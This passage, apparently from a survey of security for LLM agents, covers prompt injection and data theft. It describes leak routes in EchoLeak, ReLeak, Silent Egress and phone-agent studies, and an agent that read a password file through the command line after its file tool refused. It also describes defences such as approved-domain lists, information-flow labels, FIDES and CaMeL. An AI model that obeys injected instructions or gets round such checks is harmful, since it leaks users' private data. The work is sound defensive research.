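Bhattarai and Vu guarantee only that actions are authorised. An injection may still make the model suggest something harmful, and a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base of components and assumptions being correct, including the parser for proposed actions, the policy engine, the labelling software, the programs that operate the tools, and the audit log. The paper sets test targets, including no forbidden tool calls and wrongful blocks on fewer than 5% of ordinary tasks, but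 gives no measurements from a working system.

### The older principles

The program that checks proposed actions in this design is a reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running the program is allowed to do. Anderson (1972) described the idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, even though some of them might write programs to steal data.

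Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker can change it. The system must always invoke it, since any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or they have no grounds for believing that it works. One operating system of the time was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and an LLM with billions of learned numbers is much further from meeting this requirement.

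Anderson doubted that testing could replace this analysis. He wrote that if a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown, though every such team he knew of had succeeded.

His concept also assumes that the system has correctly identified the person behind each request. Agents undermine this assumption because a tool call carries the user's authority whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it. A monitor that checks only the user's permissions will approve both. Siu and colleagues criticise authorisation in current agents for the same reason, and this problem is why the newer proposals add provenance to the reference monitor.

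The other classical source is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which gives eight design principles. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise each in a line. Least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults matter most for agents. Copilot violated least privilege in EchoLeak. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults mean that it denies access unless someone has expressly permitted it.

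EchoLeak also shows how complete mediation differs from fail-safe defaults. Copilot's link filter blocked only what it recognised, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. The list of approved domains had a fail-safe default but lacked complete mediation, because it did not apply to the request that an approved service then made to the attacker's server.

Companies recommend least privilege for agents more often than any other principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, advises developers to limit an agent's tools and data to what is strictly necessary. It leaves open whether agents could receive each permission only when a task requires it and lose it immediately afterwards. This would suit occasional tasks better than recurring ones, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Siu and colleagues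 add that least privilege limits what an agent can do without showing whether a permitted action is right for the task. For example, an email assistant needs permission to send email, and an attacker can use that permission to steal data.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also anticipates the problem of malicious skills. It defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it.

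### The requirements side by side

The table matches the published requirements to the conditions they address. Some of the principles predate LLM agents, so their entries show where they apply to an agent.

| Requirement | What it demands | Condition it answers | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity; source authorisation | Only authenticated users command the agent | Untrusted content | Qu and colleagues; Siu and colleagues |
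| Command-data separation | Unforgeable provenance decides what counts as a command | Untrusted content | Bhattarai and Vu |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant additions to the data do not change decisions | Untrusted content | Qu and colleagues |
| Task and action alignment | The goal is authorised and each action serves it | Untrusted content; hostile users; the agent's own errors | Siu and colleagues |
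| Privilege separation | The part that reads untrusted content cannot run privileged tools | Untrusted content combined with private data or an outbound channel | Bhattarai and Vu |
| Data flow integrity; data isolation; information-flow control | Data goes only to permitted destinations | Private data combined with an outbound channel | Qu and colleagues; Siu and colleagues; Bhattarai and Vu |
| Action governance | A program without a model approves each action | Outbound channel and other powers to act | Bhattarai and Vu |
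| Tool integrity; confinement | Tools do only what they declare; borrowed programs cannot release data | Untrusted tools | Qu and colleagues; Saltzer and Schroeder |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the powers its job requires | Private data; outbound channel | Saltzer and Schroeder |
| Fail-safe defaults | The system refuses whatever nobody has permitted | All | Saltzer and Schroeder |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every access | All | Anderson; Saltzer and Schroeder |
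| Tamper-proof, verifiable enforcement | Attackers cannot alter the checker, and people can analyse all of it | All | Anderson |

Controlling where data goes is not enough to prevent theft, because an attacker can also try to change who is entitled to the data. In one of the WASP tasks that Siu and colleagues examined, the injection is meant to make an outsider an owner of a software project. That action sends no project data anywhere, but afterwards the permission list would let the outsider in. Rules about data flows therefore depend on rules about who may command the agent.

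### How existing defences measure up

Qu and colleagues rated 11 defences against their four properties, and none fully covered all four. CaMeL did best among the six systems for general agents. It derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and tracks where data came from. They rated it as fully enforcing instruction integrity and data flow integrity, but it does nothing for judgment integrity or tool integrity. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected instructions, partially protects every property except tool integrity, but it may miss an injection.

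The other five systems protect OpenClaw. NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and servers it can reach. This partly addresses malicious tools but none of the other properties. IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw combine many mechanisms and receive a partial rating on all four properties. A partial rating means that the mechanism is heuristic or handles only certain attacks, so an attacker could feasibly get around it. These three systems therefore don't guarantee any of the four properties.

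These ratings come from an analysis of designs rather than from attacks on running systems, and a system with full marks can still leak data. CaMeL has a full mark for data flow integrity, but Narisetty and colleagues report that its own developers demonstrated two side channels against it. A side channel lets information escape through a system's behaviour instead of through the data it openly sends.

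Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that enforce rules outside the model. They used eight dimensions: the enforcement mechanism, whether a model takes part in the decision, where the check happens, protection of actions, protection of confidentiality, treatment of indirect flows, overhead, and whether the defence can be added to an existing agent. The comparison relies on how each system's developers described it.

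All seven defences protect the integrity of actions. Only CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS, which track information about data as the agent uses it, get a plain "yes" for confidentiality. Progent, Conseca, FORGE and the Dual-LLM design get "partial". Coverage of indirect flows is also weak, with entries such as "not addressed" and "partly heuristic".

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that adding a defence to an existing agent is largely a solved problem, at least in prototypes, because Progent and FORGE can do it without changes to the agent. Anderson thought designers had little chance of securing a system after building it. His view has more support than that conclusion suggests, because both add-on defences protect confidentiality only partially. CaMeL requires a rewritten agent, FIDES requires its own planner, and RTBAS fits existing agents only in part. Narisetty and colleagues also note that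 a monitor with access only to the inputs and outputs of tools cannot observe how the model turned a stranger's text into the values of a tool call.

They also identify provenance as a poorly specified part of the trusted base in every system they surveyed. Each system depends on something to assign the correct origin to data. They report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if its label was forgotten, which reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults.

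A broader survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the same neglect of confidentiality. It collects 41 papers on defences up to October 2025. All 41 protect integrity, 17 protect confidentiality, and none protects availability, for instance against attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis on integrity to the defences' shared aim of stopping actions the user did not ask for.

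Of the 16 defences that monitor or restrict what an agent does, 15 protect confidentiality, compared with only two of the 25 that work on the text or on the model itself. Defences in the second group try to recognise or resist injections, so they can still prevent a theft if they stop the injection that would cause it. They offer much less protection against a leak that starts with a mistake or a malicious skill.

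The yes-or-no count also overstates the protection from defences that restrict actions. Wang and colleagues include Progent and Conseca among the defences that protect confidentiality, while Narisetty and colleagues rate both as partial. A policy that limits who may receive an agent's emails protects confidential data, but only on the routes it covers.

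## Which ways out must a defence close?

Limiting who may receive an agent's emails does not stop data from leaving through an image, a web search or a saved file. A designer who wants to remove the outbound channel has to find every such route. Willison considers this channel the easiest condition to remove, and few jobs require an agent to contact an unapproved address. Ordinary software can enforce the restriction by checking the address of each request against a list of approved ones.

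A complete defence would have to cover more than the agent's own tool calls. A browser or mail program may contact other servers when it displays what the agent wrote. Background services may open files that the agent saved. A computer looks up a server's name before it connects, and that lookup may itself leak data. Other programs on the same device may be able to read what the agent types. Each of these routes would have to be unobservable to outsiders or have software that checks what passes through it.

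### What a network rule achieves

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared rules on network traffic with instructions to the model. They built a web assistant around a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 and put an invented secret in its context window. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server. They varied where on the page the instruction was, whether the agent reached the page through a redirect, and whether the secret was to be sent whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

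At least one request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), but in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked normal, so a check on the agent's answers would have missed them.

The researchers then took one simple version of the attack that had succeeded every time and ran it 30 times against each of several defences.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
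|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around external text | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocklist of suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on outgoing requests | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

With so few runs, the difference between 67% and 57% could be chance. The result for the approved list is more informative because the injection succeeded in every run, and the agent tried to send the secret each time, but none of it left. The zero itself is unsurprising, since the attacker's domain was not on the list and the software was bound to refuse it.

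The other zeros are weaker evidence. The blocklist looked for certain words in an address, and the address Lan and colleagues give for their collection server contains one of them, but an attacker could choose an address that doesn't. The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret, because a filter that inspects a finished request should not change how often the model tries to send one. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes encoded the secret differently, but a keyword filter would then have let some of those requests through.

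Splitting the secret also makes it harder for any filter that inspects requests one at a time to catch. In the main experiment, the first request contained sensitive data in 97% of runs when the instruction was to send the secret whole, but in only 26% when it was to send it in pieces. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, with at least one request arriving in about 77% of runs, compared with 99% when the secret was sent whole.

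The setup favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view and the model had hardly any standing instructions. A larger model might resist more often, or it might follow the planted instruction more competently. The approved list works the same way whatever the model does. But the test covered only ordinary web requests, and these were easy to block because the domain plainly had no connection to the company. Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could go through a compromised legitimate site, or through a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere.

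### Approved domains that strangers could use

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, by default allows outbound web traffic only to approved domains. In January 2026, security researchers found that the list of these domains included Anthropic's own API domain, which also accepts file uploads from other customers. Willison reports that an attacker with an account there could therefore receive the user's files. The domain was genuine and the software enforced the list correctly, but approving the domain allowed uploads to every account on it.

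In the Salesforce case, from September 2025, the company's browser rule stopped its agent's answers from loading images from untrusted sites, but one of the approved domains had expired. The researchers registered it and received customers' details on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a mechanism called Trusted URLs, which covers images and also prevents the agent from producing links to untrusted domains. It still depends on someone noticing when a trusted domain no longer belongs to the party that Salesforce approved.

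In November 2025, the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity could visit only approved domains, but the default list included a public service that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up an address there. The tool for opening files refused to open one that held passwords, but the agent read it through the command line instead. Google listed data theft through the browser as a known issue that it was working to fix.

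None of these lists depended on the model's judgement, but they still failed because they approved names, while the danger depends on what a destination can do with the data it receives. A sound rule has to take into account who can read that data, whether strangers can hold accounts there, whether the service forwards requests to other servers, and who controls the name now. Hardly any of this can be determined from the domain of a large cloud service, so the rule may have to distinguish between accounts, or between reading a page and uploading a file.

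### Requests made by other software

An agent can also cause a leak without contacting an outside server itself. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. In May 2026 researchers showed that these messages could include external images. When the user opened a message, the image addresses leaked data, as in EchoLeak. Microsoft's file storage can create download links that work without a login, so leaking one short link could expose a whole file. A rule restricting recipients would have allowed such a message, because its only recipient was the user.

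On 3 December 2026 the security company Cato Networks published Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, which describes three further routes out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team behind it had discovered EchoLeak, when it was part of Aim Security. As in EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the routes:

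- **Images:** Copilot could put data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search service Bing then fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- **Saved files:** Copilot could create an Office document or PDF containing a link loaded with data. The data left later, when one of Microsoft's background processes accessed the file.
- **Code:** Copilot can run programs in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network connection. The researchers got past that restriction and sent data straight to an outside server.

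The image route closely resembles the last stage of EchoLeak, in which an approved Microsoft service also fetched content from an outside address. SearchLeak, an earlier Copilot vulnerability that required one click from the user, also relied on Bing, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak, but other services could still forward requests. The saved-file route is harder to anticipate because a separate process made the request after the agent had finished. A monitor that inspected only Copilot's own traffic would not have detected that request.

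The sandbox case is different because Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes, but the block did not hold. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the images on 15 November. Cato had submitted its last report on 20 August, so the later two fixes took at least 83 days. Cato knows of no affected customers.

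### Addresses and lookups as messages

In Claude's ordinary chat product, the tool for opening web pages has a stricter rule than an approved list. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. The model could not compose a new address with private data in it, which prevents the most obvious way of leaking through a web request. In July 2026 a researcher showed that an attacker could still offer a set of links on a hostile page and infer information from which one the agent chose. Willison reports that the demonstration recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

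A choice among *n* links can convey up to log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 26 conveys up to about 4.7 bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. The agent never had to write private data into an address, so a filter that searched each address for such data would have found none. The original rule controlled who composed the addresses, but the page's owner could still learn private data from which links the agent chose.

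Search tools can leak data more directly. In September 2025 a researcher found that the web search tool in Notion's agent accepted full web addresses as well as search phrases, so a search could deliver data to the site at that address. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses. Developers may overlook that every search sends a query to someone, because they think of searching as reading.

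A computer can send data out before it connects to a website. To find the site's numerical address, it queries the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. That query can reach a server run by the domain's owner, carrying any text included in the name. A firewall that blocks the later connection may therefore act too late. SalesBleed, a case disclosed in September 2026, sent data out through name lookups. Silent Egress did not test this channel, so its perfect result for approved domains does not apply to a system that blocks web requests but leaves lookups unrestricted.

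### Why a list of closed channels proves too little

Vendors add to their lists of known channels after each of these cases. But closing every channel on a list, however long, doesn't prove that data cannot leave, because other channels may exist. Anderson warned that failed attacks don't prove this either.

The list also goes out of date. Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, and Faisal observes that each of these became a new way for data to leave. Some ways out depend on other products, such as a mail program that loads images or a search engine that fetches pages, and the makers of those products can change them without consulting the agent's designer.

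A designer can instead start with an agent that has no outside connections, then add openings one at a time, each with its own check. With this fail-safe default, the designer reviews a few known openings rather than searching endlessly for unknown channels. The guarantee holds only if the boundary has no other gaps. The ReLeak case shows that a sandbox can have such gaps, so the software that enforces the isolation is part of the trusted base and needs the same scrutiny as the checks. Isolation must also cover whatever handles the agent's output, because an isolated agent can still leak data through images in a report opened in an ordinary mail program.

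### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is built largely on this approach. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as switching off tools "deterministically", meaning that the restriction does not depend on a model recognising an attack. For example, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. OpenAI completely disabled any feature for which it could not give a strong guarantee.

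OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists agent mode and deep research, which carries out long investigations on the web, among the features the setting disables. ChatGPT also cannot download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web, and it may not display images in ordinary answers. Users cannot approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, but they can still upload files and generate images. The setting makes ChatGPT considerably less useful for research, because stored pages may be old or missing.

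Lockdown Mode isn't designed to keep out hostile instructions, so a stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that makes an answer wrong. It also doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can turn it off for a single chat, so someone who needs a disabled feature for an unusual task can remove the protection for that task.

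Connected apps are the largest opening. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it does not automatically disable every app, and administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. It rates reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one. It considers writing acceptable with caution if only trusted people can see the result, and advises against it if the administrator can't be sure that an attacker won't see it. This advice is much closer to the rule needed in the Claude Cowork and Salesforce cases, because it depends on who can observe the effect rather than on which app is used. But administrators have to apply it by hand, and they may not know everyone who can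 see a shared record.

OpenAI says that the mode substantially reduces the risk but does not guarantee that data cannot leak, since it could still do so through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. The restrictions can still be called deterministic, because a tool that is switched off stays off whatever the model writes, but other dangerous tools may be on.

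When OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February, it said the setting was for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. On its help page, OpenAI now describes the intended users more broadly, as people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. Willison welcomed the design but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI does have other protections on by default, including sandboxing, monitoring and measures against leaks through web addresses. Its advice that most people do not need Lockdown Mode seems to reflect a judgement about who is likely to be attacked and how much inconvenience users will accept. That advice is consistent with Willison's point, which is about what happens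 if an attack comes.

### When the recipient is part of the task

Blocking unknown destinations cannot help if the user has told the agent to interact with the party stealing the data. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on phones in *Who Asked for My Data?*. Phone operating systems keep each app's private files separate and make apps ask for permission to use shared resources such as contacts. These protections don't confine a mobile agent, because it reads the screen and operates many apps on the user's behalf.

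In the study, a user asks an agent for something ordinary, such as the status of a refund in a shopping app. The app is malicious and will not show the answer until the agent supplies unrelated information, which it presents as a verification step. It can obtain the data in three ways:

- The agent reads the data in another app and types it into the malicious one.
- The agent uses the phone's own sharing function to pass on an item, such as a note.
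- The agent grants the malicious app permission to read the data for itself, which may give it lasting access to an entire address book.

Wu and colleagues built 83 scenarios across Android, iOS and HarmonyOS (Huawei's phone system), covering 11 kinds of private data. They tested nine mobile agents and five models, running each applicable combination five times, for 14,650 trials in total. They counted an attack as successful only if the malicious app obtained the chosen data. Attacks succeeded in 13,835 trials (94.44%), with little difference between the three ways of obtaining the data. The success rate ranged from 82% with Gemini 3.7 Flash to 99% with DeepSeek V4. Of the 815 failures, 458 occurred because the agent got stuck or ran out of steps, and 357 because it refused or cancelled an operation.

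The phones' own protections worked as designed. The shopping app did not have to break into the banking app or the address book, because the agent carried the data across. Four security scanners understandably flagged none of the malicious apps, since the apps contained only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions.

The researchers prepared the apps and the data, and they did not test the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The attack also requires the user to have installed a malicious app and given the agent a task in it. The 94% success rate was measured under those conditions and is not an estimate of how often phone users lose data this way. The researchers did reproduce each pattern with a real app as the data source: Alipay (a payment app), Google Keep and Google Contacts.

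Wu and colleagues also tested eight defensive settings. They tested five of these with a single agent, running each scenario once with each of the five models, for 415 trials per setting. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 94% of trials. A sentence in the user's request forbidding new permissions and the use of personal data from other apps reduced this to 50%. General security principles in the system prompt had almost no effect (93%), and combining the two gave 49%. A check on whether each step fitted the user's task reduced the success rate to 73%, and a check on permitted data transfers, adapted from Progent, reduced it to 66%.

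The ways of obtaining data differ more than the overall figures show. An explicit prohibition from the user cut successful permission grants from 95% to 15%, but copying by typing fell only to 76% and sharing to 73%. A permission dialog makes it obvious that the agent is about to give something away, whereas filling in a form looks like part of the job, even when the information has nothing to do with a refund.

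The remaining three settings were meant to hide the source app's contents from the agent. Blocking screen capture reduced successful thefts from 98.5% to 54% of 200 trials. It stopped all of them on HarmonyOS and none on iOS. Restricting the screen description that phones provide for accessibility tools made no difference, either alone or combined with the screen-capture block. Agents can read a screen in more than one way, so a defence can leave gaps in the ways data reaches the agent as well as in the ways it leaves the system. Blocking every way of reading would protect the data but also prevent the agent from using it for legitimate tasks.

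A list of approved recipients would not have helped, since the user had named the shopping app. The app was entitled to the order number but not to a bank balance. A defence therefore has to consider together what a recipient can do with data, which data it is, and what the user asked for. Wu and colleagues propose that a trusted component outside the agent check the source, recipient and contents of each transfer against the user's authorisation. If an app demands more than the user authorised, the user should have to confirm the transfer through a step the agent cannot complete for them.

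The component would have to track data throughout the task, including data the agent passes on without reading. For example, a note that an agent shares from Google Keep may contain a home address that never appeared on the screen. Wu and colleagues consider it an open problem to track data as it changes form. When an agent reads a balance in a banking app and types it into another app, the number arrives as keystrokes, with nothing attached to show that it came from a bank.

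## What can be guaranteed about where data flows?

Information-flow control, which is also part of Bhattarai and Vu's design, tracks data that an agent copies from one place to another. Dorothy Denning published the basic mathematics in 1976. Software outside the model labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, keeps the label attached as the data moves, and checks the label before the data leaves. The check does not depend on the model behaving well, so it can support a guarantee by construction. How much that guarantee covers depends on which flows the software tracks.

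### Labels and how they combine

A label can record who may see a piece of data (its confidentiality) and whether a stranger could have influenced it (its integrity). *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a simple scheme for its examples, with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A piece of data can carry neither mark, one or both, which gives four labels: {}, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. Data labelled {} is public and trusted.

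When a program computes a new value from several others, the new value receives every mark that any of them had. Each tool has a list of marks it accepts, and it rejects data that carries any other. A tool that emails outsiders might accept U but not S, to prevent leaks, while a payment tool might accept S but not U, so that a stranger can't choose the account.

Labels can also list a document's permitted readers, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. Such labels could have prevented the leak in the meeting-notes task, where an agent had to keep a possible lawsuit out of a summary for outside guests. A summary that drew on the lawsuit note would have inherited the note's restriction to staff. But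 someone would first have had to label that note separately from the rest of the minutes.

Language models make labels harder to track. In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs contribute to an output. An LLM may draw on anything in its context window, so the cautious rule is to give its output the combined label of everything there. Under this rule, after the agent reads one stranger's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of choosing which parts of the context to label and track separately.

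### A refused email

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a supplier's email, and the agent has looked up the company's bank balance. The supplier's email contains an injection meant to leak the balance. The tool for emailing outsiders tolerates U but not S.

| Step | Data | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request | {} |
| The agent reads the bank balance | The balance | {S} |
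| The agent reads the supplier's email | The email | {U} |
| The model writes a reply with all of this in its context | The reply | {} ∪ {S} ∪ {U} = {U, S} |
| The agent tries to send the reply | The reply | Refused, because the tool does not tolerate S |

The check does not examine the wording of the reply, so it would give the same result if the model had translated or disguised the balance, whereas a keyword filter might miss the balance in either case. It would also refuse a reply that did not mention the balance at all. To answer the supplier, the agent would have to write the reply in a context that had never contained the balance, or someone would have to make an exception.

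The two kinds of exception are declassification, which marks secret data as releasable, and endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Most useful agents need both, and the labels alone give no protection wherever an exception is made.

### Noninterference

Labels on data are meaningful only if they correspond to limits on what an attacker can learn. The usual standard is noninterference, which requires that a program's more sensitive inputs have no influence on its less sensitive outputs. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) credits noninterference to Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 work.

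A program satisfies noninterference if an observer who sees only its public outputs can never tell apart two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. For integrity, changing the untrusted inputs must not change any trusted output. Because the definition compares possible runs, watching an agent behave well in one run cannot establish noninterference, which requires a proof about the program.

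The definition needs adjusting for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Two runs may differ even when the secret is the same, so the definition has to be based on probabilities. Suppose an agent answers "yes" 70% of the time when the balance is high and 40% of the time when it is low. A single answer doesn't prove either case, but an observer who can ask repeatedly will learn whether the balance is high or low. Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires the distribution of observable results to be the same whatever the secret is.

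A further adjustment, termination-insensitive noninterference, permits leaks through whether a program finishes. A program might never finish because it loops forever or because a security check stops it, and whether it finishes can depend on a secret. In *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022), Hunt, Sands and Stucki give the example of a program that finishes only if a secret number is zero or less. Permitting this leak allows programs to contain loops that depend on secrets, and many such loops are harmless. According to *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015), the leak is one bit if the observer sees only the program's beginning and end, and possibly more if the program produces output along the way.

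Garby and colleagues combine the two adjustments. Let μ and ν give the probability of each observable result under two different secrets. If the probabilities in either list add up to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that the program never finishes. The two lists are *compatible* if a third list, ω, is at least as large as both at every result *q* and still adds up to no more than 1:

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, with Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

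For example, suppose the program answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time with one secret, while with another it answers "yes" half the time and otherwise never finishes. These lists are compatible, because the first can serve as ω. But if the program answers "yes" 90% of the time with one secret and "no" 90% of the time with the other, ω would have to add up to at least 1.8, so the definition rules this program out.

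If a program always finishes, compatibility means the two distributions are identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences at each result) is at most the average of the two chances of never finishing. A program that almost always finishes can therefore leak only a little in a single run.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, adds an integrity label and a confidentiality label to each message, tool call and result in an ordinary agent. The agent's planner receives each new message and decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. It also keeps a combined label for the conversation. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels before each tool call.

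Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other protects confidentiality by allowing data to go to a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the data. This second policy would limit what an agent could leak after an injection took control of it, but would not prevent the takeover. Designers can also apply different rules to different parts of a tool call. For instance, an agent might have to choose a message's recipient from trusted information but be allowed to include material from the web in the text.

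FIDES also keeps the conversation's label low by hiding data from the model. If part of a tool's result would raise the label, the planner stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, along with the rest of the result. Suppose the user wants the three latest emails forwarded to a colleague on Slack. The model can request the emails, receive a variable name in place of their text, and pass that name to the messaging tool. The emails' text does not influence the model's decision to send the message, even though the message contains it.

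If the task requires reading the hidden text, for example to summarise it, the planner can pass the variable to an isolated model that has no tools. The summary goes into another variable. An injection can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot determine which tool the planner calls next.

Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text, as when a user asks for a calendar entry if any of the emails requests a meeting. The isolated model can then answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and FIDES records that format in the label. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer affect a consequential action, a limited form of endorsement, because the answer carries at most one bit of a stranger's influence. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but could not fit a new instruction into it.

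Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy means that, for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secrets cannot change what reaches public places. But the secrets may influence which sequence the agent takes, so an observer who sees the order of its tool calls could infer something about them. Costa and colleagues deliberately left these flows untracked because, in their view, full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent to use any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read something secret.

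The result also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input, and it excludes side channels such as timing. The basic policies apply only to tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless, so they would not catch a leak like EchoLeak's. Costa and colleagues say their framework can check answers too.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose model could still choose to read the hidden text. With the checks on, they counted none against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and dismissed them. The cases they dismissed across all the agents included actions the policy had blocked, messages it allowed,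 and altered text that neither redirected the agent nor leaked anything confidential.

AgentDojo does not supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked every field used by one of its attacks as untrusted. This is a reasonable way to test whether the checks work, but it does not test whether a company could identify its own untrusted fields, because the researchers already knew where every attack would appear. With the checks on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of user tasks, depending on the environment. On average, that was about 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent completed under the same kind of checks.

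In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as a layer that labels every piece of content and passes the labels through tool calls automatically. If the deployed version treats unlabelled data as trusted, as Narisetty and colleagues report, a developer who forgets a label gets no protection for that data and no warning.

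### The branch not taken

FIDES does not track implicit flows, in which information passes through a choice without being copied. For example, a program might email "hello" to an outsider only if the bank balance is above some limit. The email contains no part of the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the limit.

Tracking software can catch this case by labelling the program's current position with the marks of every decision that led there. Inside a branch that depends on the balance, everything the program does carries S, so the email tool blocks the message.

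A harder case has been known since the 1970s. Suppose a public note starts as "high", and the program changes it to "low" if the secret balance is below the limit. If the change happens, the software marks the note as secret because the branch that made the change depends on secret data. Otherwise, the branch does not run and the note keeps its public label, so anyone who reads "high" learns that the balance is not below the limit. Software that labels data based only on the steps a program executes cannot mark the note as secret in this case.

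One remedy is to stop the program whenever it tries to change a public value inside a secret-dependent branch. This can still leak one bit, because the program stops early if the balance is low and finishes if it is high, but termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak. Another remedy is to check both branches before the program runs.

Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that Qu and colleagues rated as fully enforcing data flow integrity. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that in CaMeL a privileged model turns the user's request into code without seeing untrusted data. An isolated model reads that data but cannot alter the code, and each value carries a record of its origin and permitted readers. CaMeL refuses a direct send inside a branch that depends on a secret. But when a branch changes a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's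 label only if the branch runs, so a value that depends on a secret can end up with a public label. Garby and colleagues also found that when an untrusted value was inserted into fixed text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted.

CaMeL has another gap, outside the part that tracks labels. If the generated code fails, a retry loop asks the model for new code and runs it. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can leak one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate one such bit per run, but CaMeL's tracking does not cover the retry loop, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can collect a bit from each. Twenty bits are enough to identify any whole number below a million. Limiting what one run can leak therefore does little unless the tracking also covers whatever can start another run.

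CaMeL's developers knew that error messages could carry data back into the loop, and they censor those messages, though without a formal guarantee. They also call a formal treatment of the system a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues do not report any theft through these gaps, and they stress that none of the systems they discuss is carelessly built. They argue that a guarantee covers only the data flows a system tracks.

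### LLMbda

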